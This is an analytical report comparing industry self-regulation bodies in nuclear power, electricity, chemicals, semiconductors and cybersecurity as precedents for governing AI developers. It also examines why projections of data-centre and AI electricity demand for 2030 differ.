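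Members could protect themselves by agreeing to lift the limit when an outsider comes within, say, three months of them. This would make joining safer, but the fastest outsider's progress would then determine how long the slowdown lasted. Evaluators could apply the rule to open-weight models quite easily, since anybody can test them. A Chinese company that kept its best model private could get much closer before the members noticed.

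## What cooperation achieved in other industries

Rivals in other industries have set up joint bodies to police safety, share warnings or forecast what their industry will need. American nuclear operators, power companies, chemical makers, chip makers and companies worried about cyberattacks have all done so, with very mixed results. None of these bodies limited how much its members could produce or how fast they could advance, so they are better precedents for common standards and forecasts than for limiting the pace of AI development.

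### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's panel on the accident recommended a new safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how nuclear plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other", because another accident anywhere would turn the public and regulators against them all. This motive doesn't always lead to openness. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out, and other nuclear owners pressed for a settlement.

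INPO's inspection teams include staff from other utilities. At the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, they were visiting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The operator gets a report card and recommendations. INPO also presents its grades to the industry's chief executives in private, so the head of a badly run plant has to face other executives who could suffer for its mistakes.

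If embarrassment fails, insurance gives a utility another reason to comply. A utility must belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers. NEIL also considers INPO's inspections when setting premiums. As a last resort, INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can revoke a plant's licence. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice passed its findings on a member to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Trout describes one such disclosure that led to a company's chief executive and chief operating officer losing their jobs.

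Insurance alone had not prevented the 1979 accident, when another company, American Nuclear Insurers, already covered the operators' liability to the public. Trout thinks this suggests that mutuals are better at getting an industry to act together, but it's hard to be sure, because INPO, NEIL and tougher federal regulation all followed the same accident.

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO, and that the country has not had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. This is encouraging, but serious accidents are so rare that the record is only limited evidence that INPO prevented any. About 100 reactors running for 40 years make 4,000 reactor-years. If the industry without INPO would have averaged one accident every 1,000 reactor-years (an invented rate), it would have had only about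 a 2% chance of avoiding one over that period. At one every 4,000, the chance would have been 37%. There has also been at least one very near miss. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

In ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Jeff Place of INPO credits the utilities' own staff with most of the industry's improvement since the 1980s. INPO may also soon cover less of the industry, since Camacho reports that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join.

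### Electricity standards before and after the law

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) has had both voluntary and compulsory standards, so its history helps show how much enforcement matters. Utilities founded its predecessor in 1968, three years after a blackout across the north-eastern United States. At first it relied "entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest", according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025). Utilities had an interest in each other's reliability because a fault on one company's lines can black out its neighbours.

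In the 1990s the United States opened parts of its electricity industry to competition. A company that must compete on price has more reason to save money on precautions that mostly protect others. In 1997 a NERC panel and a federal task force both concluded that the reliability standards should become compulsory. By February 1999 NERC had approved a draft law to do this, and a broad coalition of power companies and their customers supported it. Members of Congress included the draft in several bills, but none passed.

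On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight US states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that violations of standards set by NERC, the electricity industry's reliability council, had contributed directly to the blackout. Two years later, Congress passed a law making reliability standards mandatory, using NERC's text almost word for word.

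Industry experts still draft the standards, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them and can order changes. NERC enforces the standards under FERC's supervision. By law, NERC must be independent of the companies it oversees while giving them a fair say. ElectricNet (2007) reported that violators faced fines of up to $1 million a day when the standards became enforceable in June 2007. Rick Sergel, NERC's president at the time, said voluntary guidelines had worked "very well to a point, but they were not enough".

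First and Faugust, who are lawyers at FERC, regard the arrangement as a success, though they note that under the early rules minor violations took almost as much work to handle as serious ones. The evidence that voluntary standards failed in 2003 is stronger than the evidence of what compulsory ones have achieved since. North America has not had another blackout as large, but blackouts of that size were always rare. Compulsory standards also protect only against the dangers they cover. When extreme cold shut down power plants across Texas in February 2021, no enforceable national standard yet required plant owners to protect against freezing.

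### Chemical makers without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its safety and environmental programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans had come to distrust the whole industry. The share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes such as Responsible Care only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

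Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered what companies did rather than what they achieved. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could therefore comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short. A member of its board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law often limits how far rivals can punish one another.

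King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 plants, which belonged to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Federal law required the plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the data did not depend on the association. The comparison had three steps:

1. King and Lenox weighted each release by its toxicity. They based the weights on the smallest spill that a company must report, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
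2. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally release in a given year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level.
3. They combined the plants' scores into one for each company, and compared the yearly improvement of members and non-members, allowing for differences such as size and starting level of pollution.

Members polluted more than similar companies to begin with, and then improved more slowly. The slower improvement is less certain. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, they found no significant difference linked to membership, although that comparison could use only companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their releases more fully than others. The safest conclusion is that there was no sign that membership reduced pollution. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted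 emissions by nearly half over the decade, but only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before.

King and Lenox think some companies joined Responsible Care for protection. A poor performer could point to its membership when campaigners or a court accused it of carelessness, and outsiders found it harder to tell good companies from bad ones. The legal scholar Neil Gunningham had already warned in *Policing Pollution* (1994) that Responsible Care suffered from collective action problems.

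In two later papers, both published in 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but cut its accidents by more than two thirds. An accident damages the company's own plant and may injure its workers, so the company has reason to follow advice on preventing one even without a penalty. Routine pollution, however, mostly harms the neighbours. By this logic, AI developers should readily use a rival's advice on stopping a break-in, but would need more outside pressure to reduce harms to strangers.

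Responsible Care also changed. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a new management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to follow a security programme verified by third parties. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve Responsible Care. They could do that research only because the law made companies publish their emissions.

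### A shared forecast for chip makers

The semiconductor roadmap is the closest precedent for a shared forecast of AI's electricity demand. New chipmaking machines take years to develop, so equipment makers have to start work long before chip makers need them. In 1987 and 1988 American chip companies planned joint research at a series of workshops, which led to a consortium called SEMATECH. In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, organised a roadmap covering the next 15 years.

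*International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004), written by two participants, describes how rival chip companies wrote a shared technology roadmap. Gordon Moore, then chairman of Intel, led the effort. Eleven working groups each covered one subject, such as lithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, and circulated and revised drafts. In November 1992, about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas for three days, alternating between small groups and joint sessions until they agreed. The industry's trade association then distributed the roadmap free worldwide.

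The roadmap set out when each generation of chips should arrive and what it would require. The smallest features on a chip would shrink from 0.5 micrometres (millionths of a metre) in 1992 to 0.10 in 2007. The roadmap also divided up the cost of processing a silicon wafer, allowing 35% for lithography and 25% for metal layers and etching. An equipment maker could therefore work out when a machine had to be ready and roughly what its customers could afford. The exercise also identified design, testing and packaging as areas where the industry was investing too little, and SEMATECH's board then ordered new work on them.

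Companies could agree on all this without revealing their most valuable plans. The roadmap covered what the whole industry would need, but not where Intel would build its next factory or how many chips Motorola would sell. Nobody checked whether companies followed it or punished those that didn't, but a company that ignored it might find that its suppliers had prepared for something else.

The forecast was too cautious. The roadmap expected features of 0.10 micrometres in 2007, but that year Intel began selling chips from a generation it called 45-nanometre (0.045 micrometres), though these names match physical sizes only loosely. The published schedule may even have encouraged racing, because it gave each company a date to beat. When the industry updated the roadmap in 1994, many experts doubted that chips could keep becoming four times as complex every three years. The organisers assumed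 they would anyway, because nobody could agree on how progress would slow. Forecasters of AI's electricity use could easily do the same, and utilities would then build for growth that the developers themselves were unsure of.

From 1998 the semiconductor roadmap was international, with experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States. It ended in 2016, when shrinking transistors was no longer the industry's obvious next step. HPCwire reported that the last edition projected that conventional shrinking would stop being economical in 2021. The editors had already shifted their focus to how chips would be used, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, and a broader roadmap replaced it.

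AI developers could write a forecast like the chip makers' roadmap, estimating how much power future chips and data centres will need for a given amount of computing. This would help, but utilities also need to know where and when each campus will open, and chip makers never had to share such details with one another. A developer may also gain a place in the queue by filing duplicate requests, whereas a chip maker could not get its equipment sooner by exaggerating its needs in the roadmap.

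### Who contributes warnings of cyberattacks

Since the late 1990s, American industries such as banking and health care have run information-sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). A member that detects an attack can report it to the centre, which warns the others. The Frontier Model Forum does much the same with jailbreaks.

Members are tempted to read others' warnings without sending any. In *To share or not to share*, Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019) studied 262 members of one such centre to find out what else affects their behaviour. They expected members to share more if they thought sharing was worthwhile, trusted the information they received, or hoped to get useful information or recognition in return, and to share less if it took a lot of time. They found significant links between members' behaviour and how much they shared. A centre may therefore achieve more by making reports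 quick to file and crediting those who file them than by appealing to the common good.

The best figures on who contributes come from a related government scheme, Automated Indicator Sharing, in which the centres, companies and public agencies exchange technical signs of attacks. The number of items shared rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but a single private company supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). In 2022, the federal collection had shrunk by 99% when one federal agency stopped contributing.

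The number of participants in the scheme fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024. The inspectors surveyed 135 participants, and only ten replied. Those ten found the scheme useful, but participants who had lost interest probably didn't reply.

A large volume of warnings may also contain little that is new. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) tracked a volunteer group that formed during the COVID-19 pandemic and grew to more than 4,000 members. The group mostly gathered information that the security industry already had. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* examined about 6 million records from ten public sources. It found that sharing had grown steadily but was still too limited to cover all threats, and that a few kinds of information made up most of what was shared.

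If the Frontier Model Forum ever publishes how many reports its members send, outsiders should also ask how many members sent them and how many of the reports led to a repair. The forum has only six members, so it should easily notice one that never contributes.

### The five cases compared

| | Origin | What members share | Who checks | What happens to a laggard | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
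| **Nuclear power (INPO)** | Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Inspection findings, lessons, good practice | INPO teams that include staff from other utilities | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums, referral to the regulator | No nuclear accident since 1979, but INPO's own effect is uncertain |
| **Electricity (NERC)** | Blackout of 1965 | Technical standards | NERC, under FERC's supervision | Peer pressure until 2007, then fines of up to $1 million a day | Violations of voluntary standards contributed to the 2003 blackout |
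| **Chemicals (Responsible Care)** | Public distrust after Bhopal, 1984 | Codes of practice and advice | Members themselves at first, third parties later | Offers of help, no expulsions by 2000 | No sign of less pollution, some evidence of fewer accidents |
| **Semiconductors (roadmap)** | Worry about American competitiveness, 1987–92 | Forecasts of technical needs | Nobody | Suppliers may not have what it needs | Coordinated research and equipment, but underestimated progress |
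| **Cybersecurity (ISACs and the federal scheme)** | Government encouragement, late 1990s | Warnings of attacks | Usually nobody | Usually nothing | One company supplied 89% of one collection in 2024 |

INPO and NERC have the best claim to have improved safety, and they are the only two of the five cases backed by a regulator. Five cases are too few to prove that this backing made the difference, but NERC's history is good evidence that it did, because NERC failed to get its standards followed when it had no power to punish violations.

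### How far AI meets the same conditions

King and Lenox think the nuclear industry's INPO succeeded where the chemical industry's Responsible Care did not partly because INPO had fewer members, who competed less, and partly because a regulator could step in if self-regulation failed. AI also has few leading developers, but they compete fiercely, and no regulator yet plays that role.

AI developers share a reputation to some extent. Trout expects a serious AI accident to damage every developer, as Three Mile Island damaged every nuclear operator. But AI customers can switch to a rival. Suppose that after an accident at one developer, each rival loses 4 units through stricter rules and lost trust but gains 3 from new customers, for a net loss of 1. A nuclear utility cannot take over a distant utility's customers, so it would lose all 4 and could justify spending up to four times as much as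 an AI developer to prevent the accident.

AI developers have also had only minor accidents so far, whereas the nuclear, power and chemical industries all organised after a major one. Trout sees no reason why AI developers should have to wait for one. The history is not encouraging, though, since even a good draft law for the electricity industry made no progress until 50 million people lost power.

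Cooperation is easier in a small group, because members can watch one another and each has a large stake in the result. Having fewer members also reduces the "unilateralist's curse", which Trout cites as the danger that, among many people acting separately with good intentions, somebody will misjudge the risk and go ahead. If each of five developers has a 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, and their errors are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one will make that mistake. With 20 developers, the chance is 64%. INPO addressed this danger by including every operator. The Frontier Model Forum's membership is far less complete, and anybody can modify an open model.

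AI oversight largely lacks the power to punish. METR can embarrass a developer, much as INPO can embarrass a chief executive, but it has no insurer or licensing authority to turn to if the developer ignores it. The new state laws carry smaller penalties than NERC's standards do. A power company that violated a standard for a month could be fined up to $30 million, while New York's law on frontier developers will allow up to $1 million for a first violation.

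AI developers also lack an agreed measure of safety. King and Lenox could compare chemical plants because everybody accepted that fewer pounds of a poison were better, and the law required plants to report the figures. AI companies choose their own thresholds and describe them vaguely. The incident reports that state laws are starting to require could become roughly equivalent to the chemical data if the states publish comparable figures. However, a company that looked harder for incidents would report more of them and might appear less safe than one that hardly looked.

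The oil industry is probably a better guide to the difficulties than nuclear power. After Deepwater Horizon, a presidential commission suggested that oil companies create their own version of INPO, arguing that the industry's reputation might "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members", as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* objected that oil companies used more varied technology, had trade secrets to protect, and faced a greater risk under competition law than regulated utilities did. All three objections apply to AI. The oil industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but put it within the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group.

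### Proposals to copy these models

Trout wants Congress to recreate the link between INPO and NEIL. Frontier developers would have to carry insurance against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual they owned. The mutual would inspect its members, set premiums by risk and pay for safety research. Each developer would have a vote on how the mutual treated the others, and a legal mandate could protect this joint safety work from competition law. Trout thinks the companies are unlikely to do this voluntarily. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up that Dattani co-founded, so both have a commercial interest.

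A mutual insurer could refuse to cover a careless developer, and if the law required insurance, that developer would have to improve or stop work. Paying in advance also seems to matter. From 1975, American law required nuclear operators to share the cost of any very large accident, but they would pay only after it happened. Trout notes that they formed no effective safety body until after Three Mile Island, when they began paying premiums to a mutual in advance.

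The main weakness of insurance is that an AI accident could do more damage than insurers can cover. Trout puts that limit at about $20 billion for commercial insurers. An insurer with that limit would pay the same for an accident that did $200 billion of damage as for one that did $20 billion, so it would have no more financial reason to prevent the larger one. Insurers would also have to set premiums without any record of AI catastrophes to learn from. Trout replies that they would at least be paid to think about rare disasters, which optimistic founders tend to neglect. Insurance could therefore support safety rules but would be a poor substitute for them.

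Others prefer a body like FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models with the industry's help, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that month that the body's success would depend on how the government designed it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, accepts a narrow role for such bodies but says the history of finance shows that they cannot replace public oversight.

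*Beyond Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It rates how well four ways of governing AI would support 20 technical measures for models in use, and finds self-regulation the weakest. Self-regulation would block three of the measures, because each needs a trusted outsider to certify something. This result is partly due to the paper's definition of self-regulation, which excludes industry schemes with independent auditors or accredited laboratories. Embedded evaluators might therefore raise the score.

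Researchers who study nuclear power are more hopeful about borrowing from public regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to require AI developers to show that their risks are below a set threshold before going ahead, and others to adapt the nuclear industry's rules on liability and incident reporting. These ideas need a regulator from the start, so they face the same problem of how long Congress takes to act.

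NERC's history suggests one way to shorten the wait. Its members had agreed on a draft law, a structure and a set of standards years before Congress was ready to act, and Congress adopted their text almost unchanged. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would at first lack government oversight, as NERC did before 2005. Its founders could prepare now by drafting a law that would let a public agency approve its standards and punish violations. They would need to include smaller developers and outside critics in the drafting, or the text would look like the barrier to entry that Ferguson and Gomez fear.

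## Why forecasts of AI's electricity demand differ

The semiconductor roadmap gave chip makers a single forecast to plan from, but electricity planners have many. Recent projections of American data centres' electricity use in 2030 range from about 390 to 843 TWh, a gap more than twice what those data centres used in 2024. Some of this gap comes from differences in method and definition, and would remain even if everyone agreed about the future of AI.

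### Counting chips, adding up requests and building scenarios

The most detailed method starts with the equipment. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, used it for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), an American government research centre. Much of their work concerns accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do the heavy computing for AI. The calculation has four steps:

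1. Market analysts estimate how many servers and accelerators manufacturers ship each year.
2. The researchers work out how many are still running, assuming that an AI server lasts five years on average.
3. They multiply each type of server by its average power.
4. They add storage and networking equipment, then allow for cooling and for losses in delivering power.

This method can overstate demand because it treats every shipped server as running, even one still waiting for a building or a grid connection. It can also assign chips to the wrong country. Google and Amazon design some of their own accelerators and rarely say where they install them, so Smith and colleagues had to assume that all of these custom chips go to the United States.

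Manufacturers' orders extend only six months to two years ahead, so shipment figures beyond that are forecasts. Between editions of their forecasts, analysts cut some estimates of accelerator shipments in 2030 by as much as half, but raised their revenue estimates because each chip was becoming more powerful and more expensive. A forecaster who updated the number of chips but not the power each one used would have badly underestimated electricity demand.

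Adding up connection requests is simpler and shows planners where the demand might appear, but the totals can exceed a region's peak demand. In Texas, large customers had asked ERCOT for about 63 GW by December 2024 and more than 230 GW by January 2026, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. The state's record demand is 85 GW. The IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in Britain could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand.

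These totals overstate demand because developers abandon projects, file duplicate requests and ask for larger connections than they need. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that data centres use about 50% of their connection capacity on average. At that rate, the 1 GW campus described earlier would use 4.4 TWh a year instead of 7 TWh.

Connection requests can also leave out demand, because some data centres will generate their own power. The research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned American data centres were "behind the meter", meaning that their power would come from their own side of the utility's meter, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Such a site may never request a grid connection, though it still burns gas that other power stations could use.

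EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) uses a more careful version of this method. It builds low, medium and high scenarios for 2030 from the data centres that are operating, under construction or announced in each state.

Scenarios can also start from assumptions about the economy and technology, as the IEA's four do. Its Base Case is the central projection. In the Lift-Off Case, people adopt AI faster and suppliers overcome their shortages. In the Headwinds Case, AI earns less than investors hoped and local constraints delay construction. In the High Efficiency Case, demand for AI is the same as in the Base Case, but companies meet it with less electricity.

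This approach lets planners see what would have to happen for demand to be high or low. But the scenarios come without probabilities, so a utility can't tell whether Lift-Off has a one-in-three chance of happening or a one-in-twenty chance. They also tend to miss sudden changes, since forecasters usually begin with recent trends. In practice the methods overlap. The IEA also counts chips, and uses its scenarios to vary how many chips companies will buy and how they will use them.

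### A chip-based estimate

Suppose a company runs one million accelerators. Each draws 1.4 kilowatts at full load, including its share of the server around it. The chips run at 70% of full load on average, and cooling and other uses add 20%. The calculation is:

1,000,000 × 1.4 kilowatts × 0.7 × 1.2 × 8,760 hours ≈ 10.3 TWh a year

At 50% load and 10% overhead, the same chips would use about 6.7 TWh. At 90% load and 40% overhead, they would use about 15.5 TWh, more than twice as much. Load matters more than overhead here. Changing only the load gives 7.4 to 13.2 TWh, while changing only the overhead gives 9.4 to 12.0 TWh.

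Based on Smith and colleagues' figures, even this range may be too narrow. They estimate overhead at only about 14% at sites serving AI equipment, but they expect load to vary widely with what the chips are doing. They assume that training servers do 80% of the computing they are capable of over a year, but that inference servers will do only 20% by 2030, because companies install enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many idle at other times.

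An idle AI server still draws about 20% of its maximum power. If a busy one draws the maximum (a simplification), average power is:

- Training: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 84% of the maximum
- Inference: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36% of the maximum

With 14% overhead, the million accelerators would use about 11.7 TWh a year if they all trained models, but only 5.0 TWh if they all answered requests. So a forecaster who knew exactly how many chips a company owned could still be wrong by a factor of two.

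### The latest projections

The table gives the main projections for 2030. None of the three forecasters measures quite the same thing.

| Forecaster | What the figure covers | Starting point | Projection for 2030 | Range for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IEA, April 2026** | All data centres worldwide | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh | Four cases, which diverge mostly after 2030 |
| **Smith and colleagues, June 2026** | All US data centres, without cryptocurrency mining | 192 TWh in 2024 | 649 TWh | 521–843 TWh |
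| **EPRI, 2026** | All US data centres | 4–5% of US electricity | No single figure | 9–17% of US electricity, or roughly 390–800 TWh |

The IEA published its annual *World Energy Outlook* in November. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA* that the outlook's main scenarios changed little from the year before. But those scenarios cover the whole energy system, so a large revision to the forecast for data centres would barely show in them.

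The projections for the world and the United States are hard to reconcile. If the IEA were right about the world and Smith and colleagues about the United States, all other countries together would use 301 TWh in 2030, only about 20% more than in 2025. Yet *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (Sun, 2026) reports a Chinese industry projection of 774 TWh for China alone. The American and Chinese figures add up to 1,423 TWh, about 50% more than the IEA expects for the whole world. The consultancy GlobalData's forecast is also well above the IEA's, with global use tripling by 2030, according to Power Technology's *Global data centre power consumption to rise threefold by 2030, forecasts GlobalData* (2026).

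The IEA's previous report, from 2025, forecast that American data centres would use about 430 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues used a broadly similar method and forecast 649 TWh. They attribute the difference to assumptions about how many servers and accelerators manufacturers will ship. Their shipment data ended in November 2025, so newer orders could already have changed their forecast.

Comparing forecasts by their percentage of American electricity can mislead, because the forecasts may assume different totals. EPRI's highest scenario is 17%, or about 800 terawatt-hours (TWh), while Smith and colleagues' is 15.3%, or 843 TWh. The two groups evidently expect different totals for American electricity in 2030, of roughly 4,700 and 5,500 TWh. A planner should therefore ask for the projection in terawatt-hours.

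Longer-term forecasts differ even more. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects data-centre servers to use between 446 and 818 TWh a year by 2050, according to Construction Owners' *Data Center Power Demand Could Triple Share of Commercial Electricity Use* (2026). Smith and colleagues' central estimate implies that American servers will use about 425 TWh in 2030, excluding cooling, which is close to the bottom of the EIA's range for 2050.

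National totals also don't show where power stations and lines will be needed. EPRI expects data centres to use 41–59% of Virginia's electricity by 2030, up from about 25% today, E&E News reports. For a utility in Virginia, uncertainty about that share matters more than whether data centres worldwide use 950 TWh or twice that.

### How much of it is AI

Data centres also store photographs, process payments and stream films, so AI accounts for only part of their electricity use. Forecasters estimate that part in different ways.

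The IEA (2026) counts all the electricity used by "AI-focused" data centres, which it defines as those with large numbers of accelerated servers. In its Base Case, their electricity use more than triples to about 465 TWh in 2030, which is just under half of the total for all data centres, up from less than a third in 2025. This definition excludes AI that runs in ordinary data centres and includes any other computing done in AI-focused ones.

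Smith and colleagues count servers instead. In their central estimate, AI servers use 55% of American data centres' electricity in 2030, or about 357 TWh. Adding 14% for cooling and power losses brings the total to about 407 TWh. So their figure for AI in the United States alone is close to the IEA's for the world, although the definitions don't match exactly.

EPRI counts workloads, the jobs that servers do. It estimates that AI now accounts for 15–25% of data centres' electricity use, according to ENGIE Resources' *Data Center Forecasts Continue to Rise* (2026). An accelerated server can run work unrelated to AI, so counting workloads may give a lower figure than counting servers.

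Estimates of the split between training and inference are no more certain. Smith and colleagues, relying on the research firm Omdia, assume that training took about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will take about 20% in 2030. Some of the estimates that Tanner and colleagues collected already put training's share of computing as low as 10%. A limit on training would save less electricity if training's share is smaller.

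### How earlier forecasts turned out

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in *Forbes* that the internet used about 8% of American electricity. They also thought it reasonable to expect the digital economy to use half of the grid's output within a decade, but it came nowhere near that. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab checked the assumptions behind the 8% figure and found it about eight times too high, largely because Huber and Mills had assumed too much power for each piece of equipment. Later work at the laboratory estimated that all office, telephone and network equipment together used roughly 3% of American electricity.

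Forecasters then had to explain why data centres used so little electricity. Masanet and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2020 that computing in the world's data centres grew by about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only about 6%. The energy needed for a given amount of computing must have fallen by about 20% a year. Processors improved, and software let one server do the work of several that had stood mostly idle. Companies also moved their computing from small server rooms to large cloud data centres with much better cooling.

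These gains led to an error in the opposite direction. In 2016, Berkeley Lab projected that American data centres' electricity use would stay nearly flat until 2020. AI accounted for only about 2% of servers' energy use at the time, so even a doubling of AI's use would have added little to the forecast. But companies began installing GPU servers in 2017, and American data centres' power use more than doubled over six years, according to The Star's *US data-center power use could nearly triple by 2028, DOE-backed report says* (2024).

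The next projection, from Berkeley Lab in December 2024, was that data centres would use 6.7–12% of American electricity by 2028. This looks reasonable so far. Smith and colleagues now estimate that consumption in 2024 was at the low end of the earlier report's range, and their new projection for 2028, 464 TWh, is in the middle of it. They revised their estimates for past years as well as their projection because analysts had lowered their count of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024, and industry experts had said that inference servers were idle more often than the researchers had assumed.

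Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's projection. But one year is a weak test of a forecast that runs to 2035, and the IEA is comparing its projection with its own estimate. The four largest cloud and technology companies used about 110 TWh in 2024, roughly a quarter of the world total, and even this figure is partly indirect, because the IEA worked out Amazon's electricity use from the company's figures on water.

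Other forecasters have raised their projections sharply. EPRI's new range for 2030 is 60% higher than its 2024 range, which Energy Central attributes to a surge in sites newly announced or under construction. TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (July 2026) reports that a research firm now expects American data centres to need 194 GW by 2035, 83% more than it expected in December 2025. A forecast that changes this much in seven months is an unreliable basis for planning a transmission line that takes ten years to build.

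Forecasters overestimated demand in 1999 because they assumed each device used more power than it did, and underestimated it in 2016 because they assumed the efficiency gains of the previous few years would keep offsetting growth.

### Efficiency and growing use

Efficiency is still improving quickly. The IEA reports that leading AI chips do about 30–40% more computing per watt each year. It also cites research finding that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Google says it cut the energy used by a median Gemini prompt by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025.

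However, making buildings more efficient can no longer save AI sites much electricity. Moving from an old building to an efficient one could cut a company's electricity use by about a quarter, but cooling and power losses now add only about 14% to what the computers use at AI sites. Eliminating both completely would cut a site's electricity use by just 12%.

Greater efficiency also makes AI cheaper, and people may respond by using more of it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. If each task takes a tenth of the energy, total energy use still rises if people run more than ten times as many tasks.

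The IEA says energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If both figures described the same work, the amount of work would have grown about 15-fold. Major AI providers reported only three times as many active users, so each user would have accounted for about five times as much work. This calculation is rough because the data centres also train models and run other software, but it suggests that counting users is a poor way to forecast electricity use.

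Agents make inference especially hard to predict. In the IEA's comparison, the GPUs used about 0.05 watt-hours to generate text with a medium-sized model and about 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much, for an agent that reasons through a task in several steps. Ten billion requests a day at 1 watt-hour each would use about 3.7 TWh a year. If a tenth of those requests became agent tasks at 50 watt-hours each, the total would rise to about 22 TWh. Agents can also keep working when nobody is waiting for an answer, so the hours people spend at their screens no longer limit demand.

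Even 22 TWh is less than 5% of the 465 TWh that the IEA projects for AI-focused data centres in 2030. The companies must therefore expect to use most of the planned capacity for other things, such as training, video or much more work by agents. The IEA notes that no company that published its energy use per request has said how it will divide future capacity among these uses.

### Limits on chips and money

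Chip supply limits growth for the next year or so. AI chips need specialised memory, and the IEA expects a shortage of it to last until at least late 2027 because a new chip factory takes about two years to start working. Analysts think current production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year worldwide.

Data centres made up about three quarters of the Texas connection queue in December 2024. If that share still held in January 2026, data centres had asked for more than 170 GW in Texas. That is roughly the power that nearly seven years of the world's output of AI servers would use, at the current maximum rate of production. The comparison is rough because connections also cover cooling, other equipment and spare capacity, but Texas clearly won't connect all of these projects soon.

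The ceiling could fall if other supplies run short. Chip makers need helium to cool their equipment, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before this year's conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants. The ceiling could also rise as memory makers finish new factories, which is one reason the IEA thinks growth might exceed its projections after 2030.

Finance is the other major constraint. The IEA's projection requires about $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, including its computers. At $45,000 per kilowatt, that investment would pay for about 87 GW. If investors provided a fifth less, companies would build about 17 GW less, regardless of how many grid connections they had requested.

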